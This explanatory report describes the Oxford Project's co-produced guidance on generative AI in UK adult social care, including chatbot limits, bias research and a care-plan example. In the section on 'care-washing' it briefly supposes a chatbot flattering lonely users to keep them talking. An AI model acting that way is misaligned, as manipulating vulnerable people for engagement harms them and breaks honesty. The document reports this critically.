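# The Oxford project on the responsible use of generative AI in adult social care

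## Why chatbots in adult social care needed guidance

The Oxford Project on the responsible use of generative AI in adult social care is a collaboration between people who receive care, care workers, care companies, technology suppliers and researchers. It started at the University of Oxford in February 2024 and launched its guidance in March 2025. Adult social care is practical, personal and social support for adults with a disability, illness or other need, in care homes, day centres or their own homes. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produces text, images or other content on request. The project focused mostly on text chatbots because some care staff were already using them for records that other people's safety depends on.

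### Who provides, pays for and regulates care

Much of the work in adult social care is intimate, such as helping people wash, dress and get out of bed. Care workers also help people stay active and in touch with others. According to The King's Fund's *Key facts and figures about adult social care*, about 1.59 million people work in the sector in England, about 905,000 of them as care workers. Most work for small and medium-sized private firms, of which there are around 18,500. About five million people in England and Wales also look after a relative or friend unpaid.

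Councils assess people's care needs and pay for the care of those who qualify. The main law is the Care Act 2014, as the Local Government Association's *Introduction to adult social care* explains. Councils mostly buy care from independent companies and charities. In 2024/25 they spent £34.5 billion, and 889,000 people had publicly funded long-term care, according to The King's Fund's *Councils are raiding financial reserves*. People with assets above £23,250 normally pay for their own care, and for a care home place those assets usually include the value of their house. Li and Hussein (2026), in *Understanding the adult social care market in England*, cite official estimates that 37% of care home residents paid for their own care in 2022–23.

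The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates organisations that formally provide care in England, such as care homes and home care agencies, but no single body oversees everyone who does care work. Li and Hussein see this as a risk to the consistency and quality of care. The lack of a single body also makes it harder to say who would be responsible for telling care workers how they may use chatbots.

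Scotland and Wales run their own social care systems. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Social care across the four countries of the UK*, Scotland provides free personal care and Wales caps the weekly charge for care outside care homes. They also have their own inspectors, which FutureLearn lists as the Care Inspectorate in Scotland and Care Inspectorate Wales. The Oxford Project drew its members mainly from England, with some from Scotland and Wales, so a statement from the CQC could not have applied to all of them.

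### The organisers and the pilot study

Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, organised the project with two partners from the care sector: the Digital Care Hub, which supports care providers in using technology, and Daniel Casson's consultancy, Casson Consulting. Green wrote a doctorate on human rights in care homes for older people and is now the institute's director of research, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human*. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (2026), published under the name Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green, she argues that care is a relationship no technology can replicate. But she has also been building a chatbot, called Dedicate, to give family carers advice from trustworthy sources.

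Green became interested in guidance because she found in a pilot study that some care providers were using chatbots to write care plans. A care plan is the written record of a person's needs and wishes and of how staff are to meet them, including how to move the person safely, what they can eat and what frightens them. Staff who have never met the person may rely on it. *Oxford Study Warns of AI use in Creating Social Care Plans* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump on the warning that became public on 10 March 2024, names ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Green pointed to the dangers of breached confidentiality and harm from faulty instructions. She also saw benefits, such as less paperwork and the chance to revisit care plans more often.

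The finding shows that some providers were doing this, but it can't be used to estimate how many. Reuben College's *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*, an account from the Oxford college where Green was then a fellow, gives neither the study's design nor the number of providers in it. Official statistics don't provide an estimate either. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) covers 1,085 providers in England, 73% of which kept digital care records in early 2025. But the department reused its technology categories from a 2021 survey, which predates ChatGPT, and none of them is for generative AI.

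### What people in care used chatbots for

The fullest description of use comes from the project's interviews with care workers and its conversations with providers, family carers and people who draw on care (the sector's term for those who receive it). The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 white paper, *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, reports these without giving numbers. Many care workers had not started using generative AI. They were unsure what the policies were and already had other systems to help with their work.

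Those who had started using generative AI used it mostly for writing. They produced care plans, activity plans and meeting notes, and the project team heard that this was especially common among care workers whose first language is not English. Others drafted letters and emails. Some people typed in the symptoms of a person they cared for to get ideas about what the illness might be. Others talked to chatbots about their own problems as a form of mental health support.

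Some of these uses are much riskier than others. A clumsy letter does little harm, and its author can reread it before sending it. A wrong guess about symptoms might delay a call to a doctor. IMPACT, a UK centre that helps put evidence about care into practice, drew on discussion groups for its report *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026). On mental health support, the groups worried most about young people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis, fearing that it would reflect their dark thoughts back instead of correcting them.

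The kind of tool also matters. Some products made specifically for care let a worker record an account of someone's day, then turn the recording into a report or plan. Kingston Council, in London, uses one called Magic Notes to transcribe and summarise care visits, according to IMPACT. Such a summary is at least based on something that happened. But when a worker gives ChatGPT a two-line description and asks for a care plan, most of the plan has to come from what the model has learned about people in general.

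Chatbots appealed to a sector short of time and staff. In the Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), care workers from England, Scotland and Wales who had met in Oxford in May 2024 said they often went a full day without a break and many did their training unpaid. They thought AI could cut their paperwork but not replace them. Staff shortages have eased a little since then, but the sector still had about 96,000 vacancies on any given day in 2025/26, and its vacancy rate was around three times that of the wider economy, according to Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade*.

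### Five technical limits

People told the project that chatbots helped them with heavy administrative workloads. Many also worried that they did not fully understand what chatbots could get wrong. The white paper lists five limits of the technology, each of which takes a different form in a care home than in an office.

The first is lack of context. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns patterns from a vast body of text and answers by predicting which words should come next. The Institute for Ethics in AI concludes that such systems have no understanding of the world and cannot put their suggestions in context. People dispute that as a general claim, and models have become far more capable since 2025, but the practical worry remains either way. Suppose a worker asks for an afternoon activity for a resident with dementia, and the chatbot suggests baking biscuits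 and eating them together. That is a nice idea for most residents, but it is a choking hazard for one who has trouble swallowing, and the chatbot cannot take this into account if the worker left it out of the request.

The best-known problem with chatbots is that they can invent facts, called hallucinations. A chatbot drafting a care plan from sparse notes might add an allergy nobody recorded or a dose of medicine nobody prescribed, and state it as confidently as the rest. The care workers who met in Oxford warned their colleagues that an answer can sound reliable but be entirely made up, and that they should verify it before acting on it.

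How much do current models invent? The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts factual questions to them in fields that include health and law, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. The name is a little misleading. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. It takes the remainder and gives the share to which the model gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

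hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Around the end of October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The one with a rate of 4% would give one or two wrong answers among the other 40 and would mostly admit that it did not know. The one with a rate of 14% would give five or six wrong answers, so it would be wrong on about 6% of all the questions rather than 14%.

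For a care provider, the difference between models is probably the most useful finding. Every other model in the comparison had higher rates than those three, and a worker who opens an app may not know which model it uses. A care manager would also want to know how often a model adds something false to a care plan when given a worker's notes, but the test measures recall of facts instead.

A chatbot's answer can also be bad advice even if nothing in it is false. The white paper gives the example of a worker who asks how to help someone up after a fall and gets a reply that sounds sensible but may not describe the safest method. Good practice in care changes too, and a model trained before a change may still recommend methods the sector has abandoned.

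Privacy was another concern. A care plan holds some of the most sensitive information about a person, and anyone who pastes it into a public chatbot hands it to the company that runs the service. Data protection law applies to the companies that build and deploy these systems, but the Institute for Ethics in AI points out that users can rarely tell how a system collects, stores or shares what they type. Removing the name may not be enough, since it is sometimes possible to work out who anonymous data describes. In a home with ten residents, an age, a diagnosis and a former occupation would probably identify someone. The care workers advised against putting any identifiable or sensitive data into products like ChatGPT. IMPACT regards closed systems, which keep data within an organisation's control, as more secure, but says staff still have to check what they produce. It adds that AI is hard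 to understand, which makes it hard for people to give informed consent to its use in their care.

The fifth limit is bias. Models reproduce the prejudices in the text they learn from, and in care these can affect how serious a person's needs appear in written records. IMPACT points to research on gender bias by Sam Rickman and colleagues, which the London School of Economics publicised as showing a risk that AI tools downplay women's health needs in social care. If a summary makes a woman's needs look milder than a man's identical needs, whoever decides on her support may offer her less. Staff who share the bias are unlikely to notice it in the output, and the white paper describes this case as especially worrying.

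Some of the danger lies in how people use the tools. The joint statement that the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) published after the project's first meeting lists bias and false information as risks, but also entering personal data, not asking for consent and not checking the output. A better model would reduce bias and false information but do very little about how staff used it, so they needed guidance on what was acceptable.

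### No official guidance

The University of Oxford's *Experts call for responsible use of generative AI in adult social care* states that in February 2024 there were no guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI for people who receive care, for providers and family carers, or for technology developers. The joint statement included a call for clarity about the positions of government and the regulator, among other things.

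The white paper describes the rules as of April 2025, by which time they had changed less than the technology. The UK had no general AI law. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority had each published material on AI, but neither the CQC nor the other health and care regulators had issued clear guidance on introducing AI into care. Nor had anyone worked out what AI meant for the Care Act or for mental capacity law, which governs decisions on behalf of people who cannot make their own. A manager who wanted to record visits to a resident with advanced dementia and have software write them up would have immediately faced the question of how mental capacity law applied.

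Existing law still applied when a chatbot was involved. In 2024, for example, data protection law covered care plans as it had before. But the social care sector had no official guidance on how such duties applied to this new kind of tool until after the project had written its own. Meanwhile, the government was encouraging adoption. In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, it announced that it intended to roll out AI across public services.

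The uncertainty was hard on staff. The care workers' statement called on employers to set out in a policy whether, when and how staff might use AI, and to accept full responsibility for any harm when staff had followed it. Until employers did this, the statement advised colleagues to get permission in writing, because they might otherwise be liable if something went wrong. Social workers were in a similar position. For *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Stone (2025) surveyed and interviewed social workers who supervise students on placement. None of them knew of an AI policy at their employer, and the few who were trying out the tools often did so in secret.

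## How the statement and the guidance were written

The Oxford Project tried to fill this gap by having the people affected write the guidance together. It began with a one-day roundtable at Reuben College on 1 February 2024, for about thirty organisations and individuals. The three organisers wrote for Charity Digital that social care had adopted new technology before without involving everyone concerned, and that they wanted to avoid repeating this. According to Scottish Care's *Statement on the responsible use of generative AI in social care published*, the day aimed to build a shared understanding of what generative AI could do in care, including its benefits and difficulties.

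### The Oxford Statement

Within three weeks the group had published the Oxford Statement (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2024). The group wanted any rules about AI to be based on a definition of care built on human rights and trusting relationships. It thought AI's main purpose should be "augmentation", meaning better care, more autonomous lives for people who draw on it, and support for those who provide it.

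The group promised a shared framework within six months, by autumn 2024. It also said the sector needed practical guidelines, a training plan, a roadmap of existing uses and a collection of lessons from other countries. It missed the deadline, and the guidance came out in March 2025, almost fourteen months after the roundtable. The white paper's list of outputs doesn't include a training plan, a roadmap or a collection of international lessons.

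The statement's page lists 26 endorsers. Nearly half are care providers or their associations, such as Care England and the Homecare Association. The rest include technology companies, charities, researchers and bodies close to local government. Two of the endorsers, the Digital Care Hub and Casson Consulting, helped organise the project. The white paper gives the number as over 30, with no explanation for the difference. The higher figure may include later signatories, or people at the roundtable who signed as individuals.

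The list includes no trade union and no organisation run by people who draw on care. It does include the Care Workers' Charity, which helps care workers but does not negotiate with their employers. The lack of a union matters because some of what care workers wanted from the project, such as protection from liability, is the kind of thing unions negotiate.

### The care workers' roundtable and the working groups

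Care workers had their own roundtable at Reuben College in May 2024. Twenty-one took part, according to The Care Workers' Charity's *Care Workers on The Ethical use of AI in Social Care*, and the charity paid them for their time and covered their expenses. The only other participants the charity mentions are university researchers, so the workers could presumably talk about employers more freely than at a mixed meeting.

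The twenty-one participants began drafting their statement that day. They also discussed consent, both for people receiving care, who should know if AI plays a part in it, and for staff, who should know if a device such as Alexa is recording them. The group was too small to speak for the whole workforce, but it could point out problems that managers might miss.

Working groups led by volunteers did most of the writing. Some were for care workers, care providers, technology suppliers and people with experience of drawing on care, while others worked on ethical principles and on evaluating how care organisations govern AI. The white paper gives the number of groups as five but lists more. A steering group set the overall direction, and an overarching co-production group scrutinised all the drafts.

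*Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, 2026) reports that each group met three to five times. Members started with their own experiences of AI products and left definitions for later. Each group then chose what to write. Green told Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) that the suppliers' pledge came about this way. The suppliers wanted to show that they were responsible and had to work out what this would mean in practice.

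Co-production means that people who draw on care are equal contributors, which is hard to achieve when the subject is technical. Slides from a workshop in July 2025, SCIE's *Co-producing guidelines on data and AI* (2025), note that experts tend to dominate such conversations and speak a different language. (SCIE is the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity.) The people who drew on care therefore began with three online workshops of their own:

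1. They shared what they already knew, hoped and feared.
2. They heard from invited experts, then took time to work out what they thought themselves.
3. They refined their ideas and decided which mattered most.

They joined the other groups only after this, for three more online workshops. The organisers encouraged people to discuss their disagreements and look for compromises, and together they produced a first draft of the guidance. The order was sensible because someone who has already worked out a position with others is harder to talk out of it when a supplier or a large care company is also taking part.

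### Technology companies and open membership

Any organisation or individual could join the project and its steering group, but private technology companies could sit on the steering group only on special terms. The Institute for Ethics in AI says these terms were meant to prevent an unfair competitive advantage, but does not specify them. A company on the steering group could learn early what care providers would soon ask of suppliers, or push for requirements that its own product already met.

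Terms like these protect companies from one another, but do less to protect people who draw on care from the influence of the industry as a whole. The trade association for technology companies, techUK, had a seat on the steering group, as its *Digital Transformation and AI in Local Authorities* (2025) reports. That is not improper in a project meant to include suppliers, but it makes the balance of the other members more important.

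That balance is difficult to judge. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI* puts the number of contributors at over 50 individuals and organisations, the white paper at over 70, and Emmer De Albuquerque Green at more than 100 representatives. The counts may all be right, because one organisation can send several people and the project grew over time. But none comes with a breakdown that shows what share of the contributors were people who draw on care.

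The white paper thanks five working group leads, including the chief executives of Scottish Care, the Homecare Association and the Care Workers' Charity, and John Boyle, who founded a consultancy. People who draw on care took part through the National Co-production Advisory Group, whose members have experience of care and work with Think Local Act Personal, a partnership that promotes personalised care. The group is the closest to a user-led organisation among the publicly named participants.

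No trade union appears among them. The white paper doesn't name everyone who took part, so a union may have been involved, but there is no sign that one helped to lead the work. Unions do have an interest in the subject. A separate course, *A Workers Guide to AI in Social Care*, passes workers' comments anonymously to local branches of the union UNISON.

Membership was open, so the organisers did not formally exclude anyone, but the people who took part may not have been typical. People who join a year of online meetings tend to have time, a good internet connection and some confidence in discussion, and a person with advanced dementia or a care worker on back-to-back shifts may have none of these. *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (Rivers, 2025) reports a related warning from Peter Zein, who advises Kent Council from his own experience of care. He told the summit that AI suits people who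 can talk or use their fingers, and that manufacturers forget those who can't. He added that he could not have been there to speak without technology.

### The deliberation and the summit

In March 2025 more than 50 participants met in Oxford to settle the definition and the guidance. Donald Macaskill, the chief executive of Scottish Care, described in its *Can Ai enhance the humanness of care?* finally meeting people after more than a year of online contact in which they had all "struggled" to draw up the statements. The participants reached some new compromises in person but left some disputes open. Emmer De Albuquerque Green lists doubts about who would pay for AI systems, mistrust of care providers and policymakers, and a fear that organisations would use "co-production" as a slogan.

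The public AI in Social Care Summit took place on 27 March 2025, with over 150 participants. The smaller meeting probably settled the wording of the definition and the summit launched it, because the guidance was ready for publication that day. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care Summit* describes the definition as agreed "as part of the summit", which could also mean that all the participants decided on it.

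Speakers and audience members at the summit argued about many issues beyond the new documents. Some feared that managers would cut costs in the name of efficiency, according to Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University*, and others asked how people who lack mental capacity could give informed consent. *AI in social care*, Griffith's (2025) account for Social Care Wales, reports that care workers worried about losing their skills as well as their work. A note at the end of the account says that Copilot wrote its first draft.

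In December 2025 the Institute for Ethics in AI brought care leaders back to Oxford, this time to Balliol College, to review the guidance before a second summit planned for March 2026.

### What counts as responsible use

Under the agreed definition, the use of AI in care is responsible if it "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". The group named human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing among these values. The definition applies to anything related to a person's care, so it covers AI that plans staff rotas as well as a chatbot that drafts care plans. A tool that leaves all these values unchanged would not meet the definition, because the tool has to support them.

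The group reached this wording by first asking what good care does for people, and then how AI might help with that or endanger it. The white paper calls this a value-led approach and contrasts it with starting from a problem, such as staff shortages, or from a desired result, such as faster work.

The order of the questions can change the answer. Suppose a care home buys software that writes up notes and saves each worker half an hour a shift. If the home's problem was paperwork, the software has solved it. A value-led manager would also ask how the half hour is used. Care improves if staff spend it with residents, but if the home shortens the shift instead, residents gain nothing from the same time saving. The Centre for Care (2025), a research centre, similarly criticises efficiency as a measure because it fits a "time and task" view of care in which faster is better.

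The contrast with efficiency is easy to overstate, however. When a care home is short of staff, a resident may wait forty minutes for help to reach the toilet and lose dignity as a result. A tool that freed a worker to come sooner would protect that dignity. The value-led approach allows for this, since people can consider problems and results as long as they judge them by the values. But a group that starts by asking what AI might damage could easily pay too little attention to the harm staff shortages already cause.

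### What "unfairly breach" leaves open

The word "unfairly" implies that some breaches are fair, but the white paper does not say how to identify them or who should do so. The European Convention on Human Rights suggests a possible test. A public authority may interfere with someone's privacy if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate and the interference goes no further than necessary, but no aim can justify degrading treatment. By this test, a sensor that registers when a resident gets out of bed at night might be a fair breach of privacy, while a camera in the bathroom probably would not be if a less intrusive device could do the job.

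The definition also has a grammatical problem. "Unfairly" applies only to "breach", so the definition seems to rule out undermining or harming a value however good the reason. The bed sensor undermines privacy at least slightly, so a literal reading would forbid it regardless of whether the breach was fair. Emmer De Albuquerque Green omits "unfairly" when she paraphrases the definition, which makes it stricter still. She may only have been shortening it, but a care provider that relied on her version would have less room for compromise.

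Conflicts between values are harder. The definition does not list safety, though it could fall under wellbeing or human rights. A man with early dementia, for example, might live alone and have started to fall. A monitoring system might allow him to stay at home, which supports his independence, but it would also track his movements around the house. His council might then decide that he needs one visit a day instead of two. He would be safer in one respect but also lonelier. In their podcast, Green told Tang about this fear of reduced visits.

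She also described a case in which the safe answer failed. A person's AI assistant had been good at helping them remember things. When the person fell, a supporter asked it how to get them up, and it advised calling an ambulance, but none was available because of a shortage. The advice might have been right on another day, so nobody could have judged the tool properly without knowing about the local emergency service.

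The definition does not rank the values, so it doesn't settle what should happen to the man with dementia. Under mental capacity law in England and Wales, he may refuse the monitoring if he is able to make the decision himself, even if everyone around him thinks that unwise. If he is not able to, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests and consider less restrictive options. The definition can help that person see what is at stake, including the lost visit, which might not come up in a discussion about falls.

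People who accept the definition can still disagree about what it requires. At the summit, Kate Hamblin, who directs the Centre for Care, argued that bias and opacity in how generative AI uses data make it hard for people to consent meaningfully. Rivers reports that Boyle, who co-wrote the white paper, thought that personalised care needs more personal data and that for users "the risks are worth it for the benefits". Under the definition, Hamblin could appeal to choice and control, and Boyle to wellbeing. In *How must artificial intelligence (AI) be used to help, not hinder*, Thorn describes the project's aim as "sufficient consensus" across a diverse group. A definition that suppliers, care providers and people who draw on care could all accept probably had to leave such questions open.

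### From a definition of AI use to a dispute about care

Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues (2026) have since taken the argument beyond the UK guidance and applied it to the care of older people, in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (*The Lancet Healthy Longevity*). They object that most discussion of AI in care starts from perceived problems, above all staff shortages, and tries to solve them by automating tasks. In their view this overlooks how complicated care systems are and can make care worse. They propose the value-led definition as the starting point for policy as well as practice.

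The paper is a Personal View, the journal's format for opinion, so it makes an argument and does not test whether value-led decisions lead to better care. It is also not independent of the project, because co-author Tyler Reinmund led one of the working groups and the other two co-authors, Hamblin and the geriatrician Samir Sinha, spoke at the summit.

By July 2026 the focus of Green's criticism had moved from how care organisations use AI to how technology companies talk about it. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney (2026) cite Anthropic's wish for its model Claude to show genuine care for users, and OpenAI's proposal to help workers who lose their jobs move into care and similar work. They warn of "care-washing", in which a company sounds concerned for people's wellbeing while acting mainly in its own interest. For example,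 a chatbot might flatter lonely users to keep them talking, or a monitoring product might collect intimate data in a care home, where residents can't easily opt out.

They also worry that people who come to believe software can care may expect less human contact and accept a simulation in its place. Companies may also gain moral authority from caregiving while caregivers, many of them women and long undervalued, get fewer resources because governments see AI as the answer to their needs. Green links this to the Oxford Project in a shorter version under her own name, arguing that people must define what they value about care before they can say what responsible technology in care looks like.

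The essay is weakest on care-washing. Showing that a company is doing it requires comparing the company's words with its conduct, but the essay quotes OpenAI and Anthropic without connecting either company's language to a particular uncaring act. Also, a model that attends to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity comes close to meeting the Oxford definition. The worry about lower expectations is stronger because it would hold even if every company meant what it said.

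In their essay, Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues concede that talk of care could make caregiving more visible and that AI can support caregivers if companies build it around people's needs. They want AI to remain a tool, and they call for minimum standards, independent oversight and a structured way for caregivers to take part. Macaskill had been more hopeful after the 2025 summit, writing that AI could make care more human by giving staff more time to be present. The two positions are compatible if AI remains a tool.

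Four months before the essay, the same institute's interim director had made a counter-argument in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026). Harcourt argued that criticism of AI can become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. The paper was about AI ethics in general, but the argument also applies to care. If a council replaces a daily visit with a sensor, the company that sold the sensor may have described it in misleadingly warm language, but the council is still responsible for cutting the visit.

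## How to apply the guidance to an AI tool

The Oxford Project published several documents alongside its definition, because a definition alone is not enough for a manager to decide about an AI tool. Most were written by and for a particular group. None is binding, and a manager would have to combine several to reach a decision.

### The "I" and "We" statements

The main guidance consists of "I" statements, which describe what a person who receives or gives care should experience, and "We" statements, which describe what an organisation should do. The Institute for Ethics in AI suggests that people who draw on care and care workers use the "I" statements to check whether an organisation is using technology responsibly. Care providers, councils and technology companies should ask whether the "We" statements match how they would describe their own work. According to Care Talk, the statements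 describe good practice, not necessarily what people experience now. A provider that doesn't meet one of them has something to improve but hasn't broken a rule.

The project's principles for practice cover eleven areas, according to Emmer De Albuquerque Green. Four concern what care is like for the person: better care and support, human contact, accessibility, and choice and control. Another four concern the technology, namely its transparency, its sustainability, its biases and the privacy of people's data. The remaining three are co-production, training and continuous improvement. She explains some of the eleven briefly. Put into the form of the guidance, four of her explanations would read roughly like this (the wording is illustrative, not the project's):

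- Choice and control: "I can make an informed choice about the AI that I use or that others use in my care."
- Training: "I can learn about the AI systems that my care provider uses."
- Accessibility: "We choose systems that people with different needs can use, and we don't let the cost create new inequalities."
- Continuous improvement: "When people tell us about a problem, we improve the system or reduce the risk."

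Someone who knows nothing about AI can still answer an "I" statement. "We" statements are easier to abuse, because the organisation is judging itself and most managers would say they act on feedback. The two forms are probably most useful together. For example, a manager who agrees with the "We" statement on feedback could learn that most clients say nobody has ever asked them for any.

In *Into Perspective*, Katie Thorn, who led the project for the Digital Care Hub, describes a second framework with six principles: fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, empowerment and sustainability. These overlap with the list of eleven, but that list has no headings for safety or accountability, and the six principles don't include human contact. A provider that used only one list could easily miss a question.

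### What each group asked for

The care workers' statement is the most concrete of the documents. Besides a clear policy and protection from blame, the Careworkers' Charity group wanted employers to provide training at different levels, with basic awareness for everyone and a contact person for those with less training. They wanted AI awareness to become part of the Care Certificate, the standard induction training for new care workers. They also asked employers to provide work devices, so that nobody would have to use their own phone, and to cover any data or software costs.

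They wanted developers to be honest about a product's limits instead of giving a "sales pitch", and to pay care workers fairly for helping to design it. They asked councils and policymakers to balance spending on AI with more money for pay and training. They thought regulators should train their own inspectors in AI and explain good practice under the rules of each UK nation. They also advised colleagues to learn how a chatbot works before using one, and to treat it as one source alongside colleagues and GPs.

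The suppliers' pledge is for companies that sell technology to the care sector. Digital Care Hub's *Oxford project on responsible use of AI in social care* lists the pledge's seven headings. Three are about how companies make their products: ethical innovation, responsible development, and inclusivity and diversity. Another three are accountability, transparency, and continuous learning and collaboration. The seventh, which is the most detailed, is about using data responsibly and promoting this in the company's software. It covers working with users and educating them, being open, providing training, and dealing with risks and incidents.

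Unpaid carers and people who draw on care had their own report, which Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025) introduces. It sets out principles and practical problems, and calls for urgent action from government and regulators in some areas.

The project's working group for care providers also produced guidance. The Homecare Association's *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025) announced guidance from Digitising Social Care, a national programme. That guidance is based on three meetings of care providers and covers sensors, chatbots, facial recognition and data analysis. The notice does not connect it with the Oxford Project, so it may not be the working group's guidance.

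### An illustrative example: drafting care plans

Suppose a home care agency has forty clients and its staff want a chatbot to draft care plans. One client, Mrs Hughes, is 81. She had a stroke last year and needs thickened drinks, because thin ones can get into her airway.

The manager first has to decide whether to allow this. Thorn reports "serious concerns" about using generative AI to develop care plans or decide what people need, because of the risk of errors and the importance of professional judgement. She sees more promise in summarising documents and drafting standard letters. But neither she nor the white paper rules out using AI for care plans, and the care workers leave the policy to each employer.

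A sensible policy would let a chatbot write up a care plan but not decide what goes in it. For example, after an assessor visits Mrs Hughes and agrees with her what help she needs, the chatbot may turn the assessor's notes into a readable plan, but it may not add needs, risks or visit times. This would fit a principle in the CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, that AI can enhance human decision making but not replace it. The policy is hard to enforce because a chatbot given thin notes tends to add details that aren't in them. If assessors' notes got shorter while the plans stayed the same length, or if different clients' plans began to share sentences, the chatbot would probably be deciding some of the content.

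When choosing a tool, a care provider can use the headings of the pledge as a list of questions for the supplier: which model the product runs on, what it gets wrong, where the notes go, whether the company trains on them, and whom the company tells when something goes wrong. These questions still apply if the supplier has signed the pledge, because signing is voluntary and does not certify a product. A small agency may struggle to get answers, since small care providers have little power next to large technology companies, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI. It is a bad sign if a supplier cannot name its model or changes it without telling customers, whether or not it has signed.

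Data protection may determine which tool the agency can use. The care workers advise keeping sensitive information out of products like ChatGPT, which would exclude Mrs Hughes's stroke and swallowing problem. Without those details, a chatbot can write only a generic plan for her. Leaving out her name would not be enough. The agency could therefore use a public chatbot for blank templates at most. For real plans, it would need a product whose contract keeps the data under the agency's control.

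The care workers' advice gives no test for whether such a product is safe enough. Data protection law helps a little, because it usually requires an organisation to assess the risks before it uses health data in a new and risky way. Breaches would be hard to detect, because a worker who pastes notes into an app on their own phone leaves no trace in the agency's systems. Granting the request for work devices would therefore help protect privacy as well as being fairer to staff.

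Mrs Hughes should hear about the software before anyone uses it for her plan. The project's principles call for informed choice, and the CQC expects people to have the information they need to make decisions about their care. How to do this in practice is less clear. SCIE devoted its first "AI Practice Surgery" to consent in August 2026, two and a half years after the first Oxford roundtable. According to SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), 54 people from councils and other parts of adult social care attended.

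A principle of informed choice does not settle what happens if Mrs Hughes says no. Presumably someone would write her plan by hand, but if that took a week longer, refusing would put her at a disadvantage. Data protection law often allows care providers to process records on grounds other than consent, so the agency could obey the law without asking her and still fall short of the guidance. It could test its explanations by asking clients a month later whether software had helped to write their plans, since their consent meant little if hardly any of them knew.

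### Can staff catch the errors?

All of this still depends on someone reading the draft properly. The care workers' advice to verify a chatbot's answers does not cover who should check a care plan, how long they should spend on it or what they should check it against. In the example, the best person to check it is the assessor who met Mrs Hughes. She can compare the draft with her notes and then go through it with Mrs Hughes. Two pieces of independent research suggest that checking a draft properly is harder than it sounds.

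The first, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), is an experiment by a researcher at the London School of Economics. Rickman took descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at one London council had written between 2010 and 2020, and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. For example, Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, with the same illnesses and the same flat. Four models, BART and T5 from 2019 and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024, then summarised both versions in each of the 617 pairs at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the facts in each pair were identical, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model.

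Llama 3 showed no significant differences. The older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, and the table gives the number of times it used certain words.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
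| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall gaps are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but individual pairs of summaries can differ much more. In one pair, the man's summary described an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The summary of the same record for a woman read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary called "health complications".

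For anyone who has to check drafts, the most important result is that the models rarely added medical terms that weren't in the original. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 terms and found only 18 such additions across all four models, or about one for every 1,600 summaries. The gender differences came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries. A reviewer looking for false statements would find nothing wrong with "health complications", because it is true, and wouldn't see the man's version that would have made the omission obvious.

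The study has limits. Both 2024 models were small even then, and today's models may do better or worse. The records were short, at most 500 words, and came from one council. Rickman also used Llama 3 to tidy the texts and swap the genders, which might have made Llama 3's own summaries more consistent. Nobody tested whether social workers who read the summaries would have offered women less care. Summarising a full record also differs from drafting a plan from brief notes, which leaves more room for invented details. Still, the contrast between two models from the same year is good evidence that a provider can't judge one product by another.

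The second piece of research asked social workers about their experience of tools that transcribe and write up conversations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, published it in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for people with social care disputes, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Many social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. But the institute found approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", and concluded that nobody was fully assessing the risks of bias and hallucinations.

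The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* (Parker, 2026) quotes the report's finding that social workers took full responsibility for the tools, but differed greatly in how accurate they thought the tools were and in what they understood by having a "human in the loop". If two colleagues mean different things by checking, they will check differently under a policy that only says "check the output". Parker writes that transcription could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that poor review could have serious consequences.

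Interviews with 39 people cannot show how many errors reached official records, but they suggest that the problem would be worse in the home care agency. Social workers are registered professionals with a degree, and a transcription tool may leave a recording to check against. A care worker reviewing a chatbot's draft may have less training, less time and only a page of notes to check it against.

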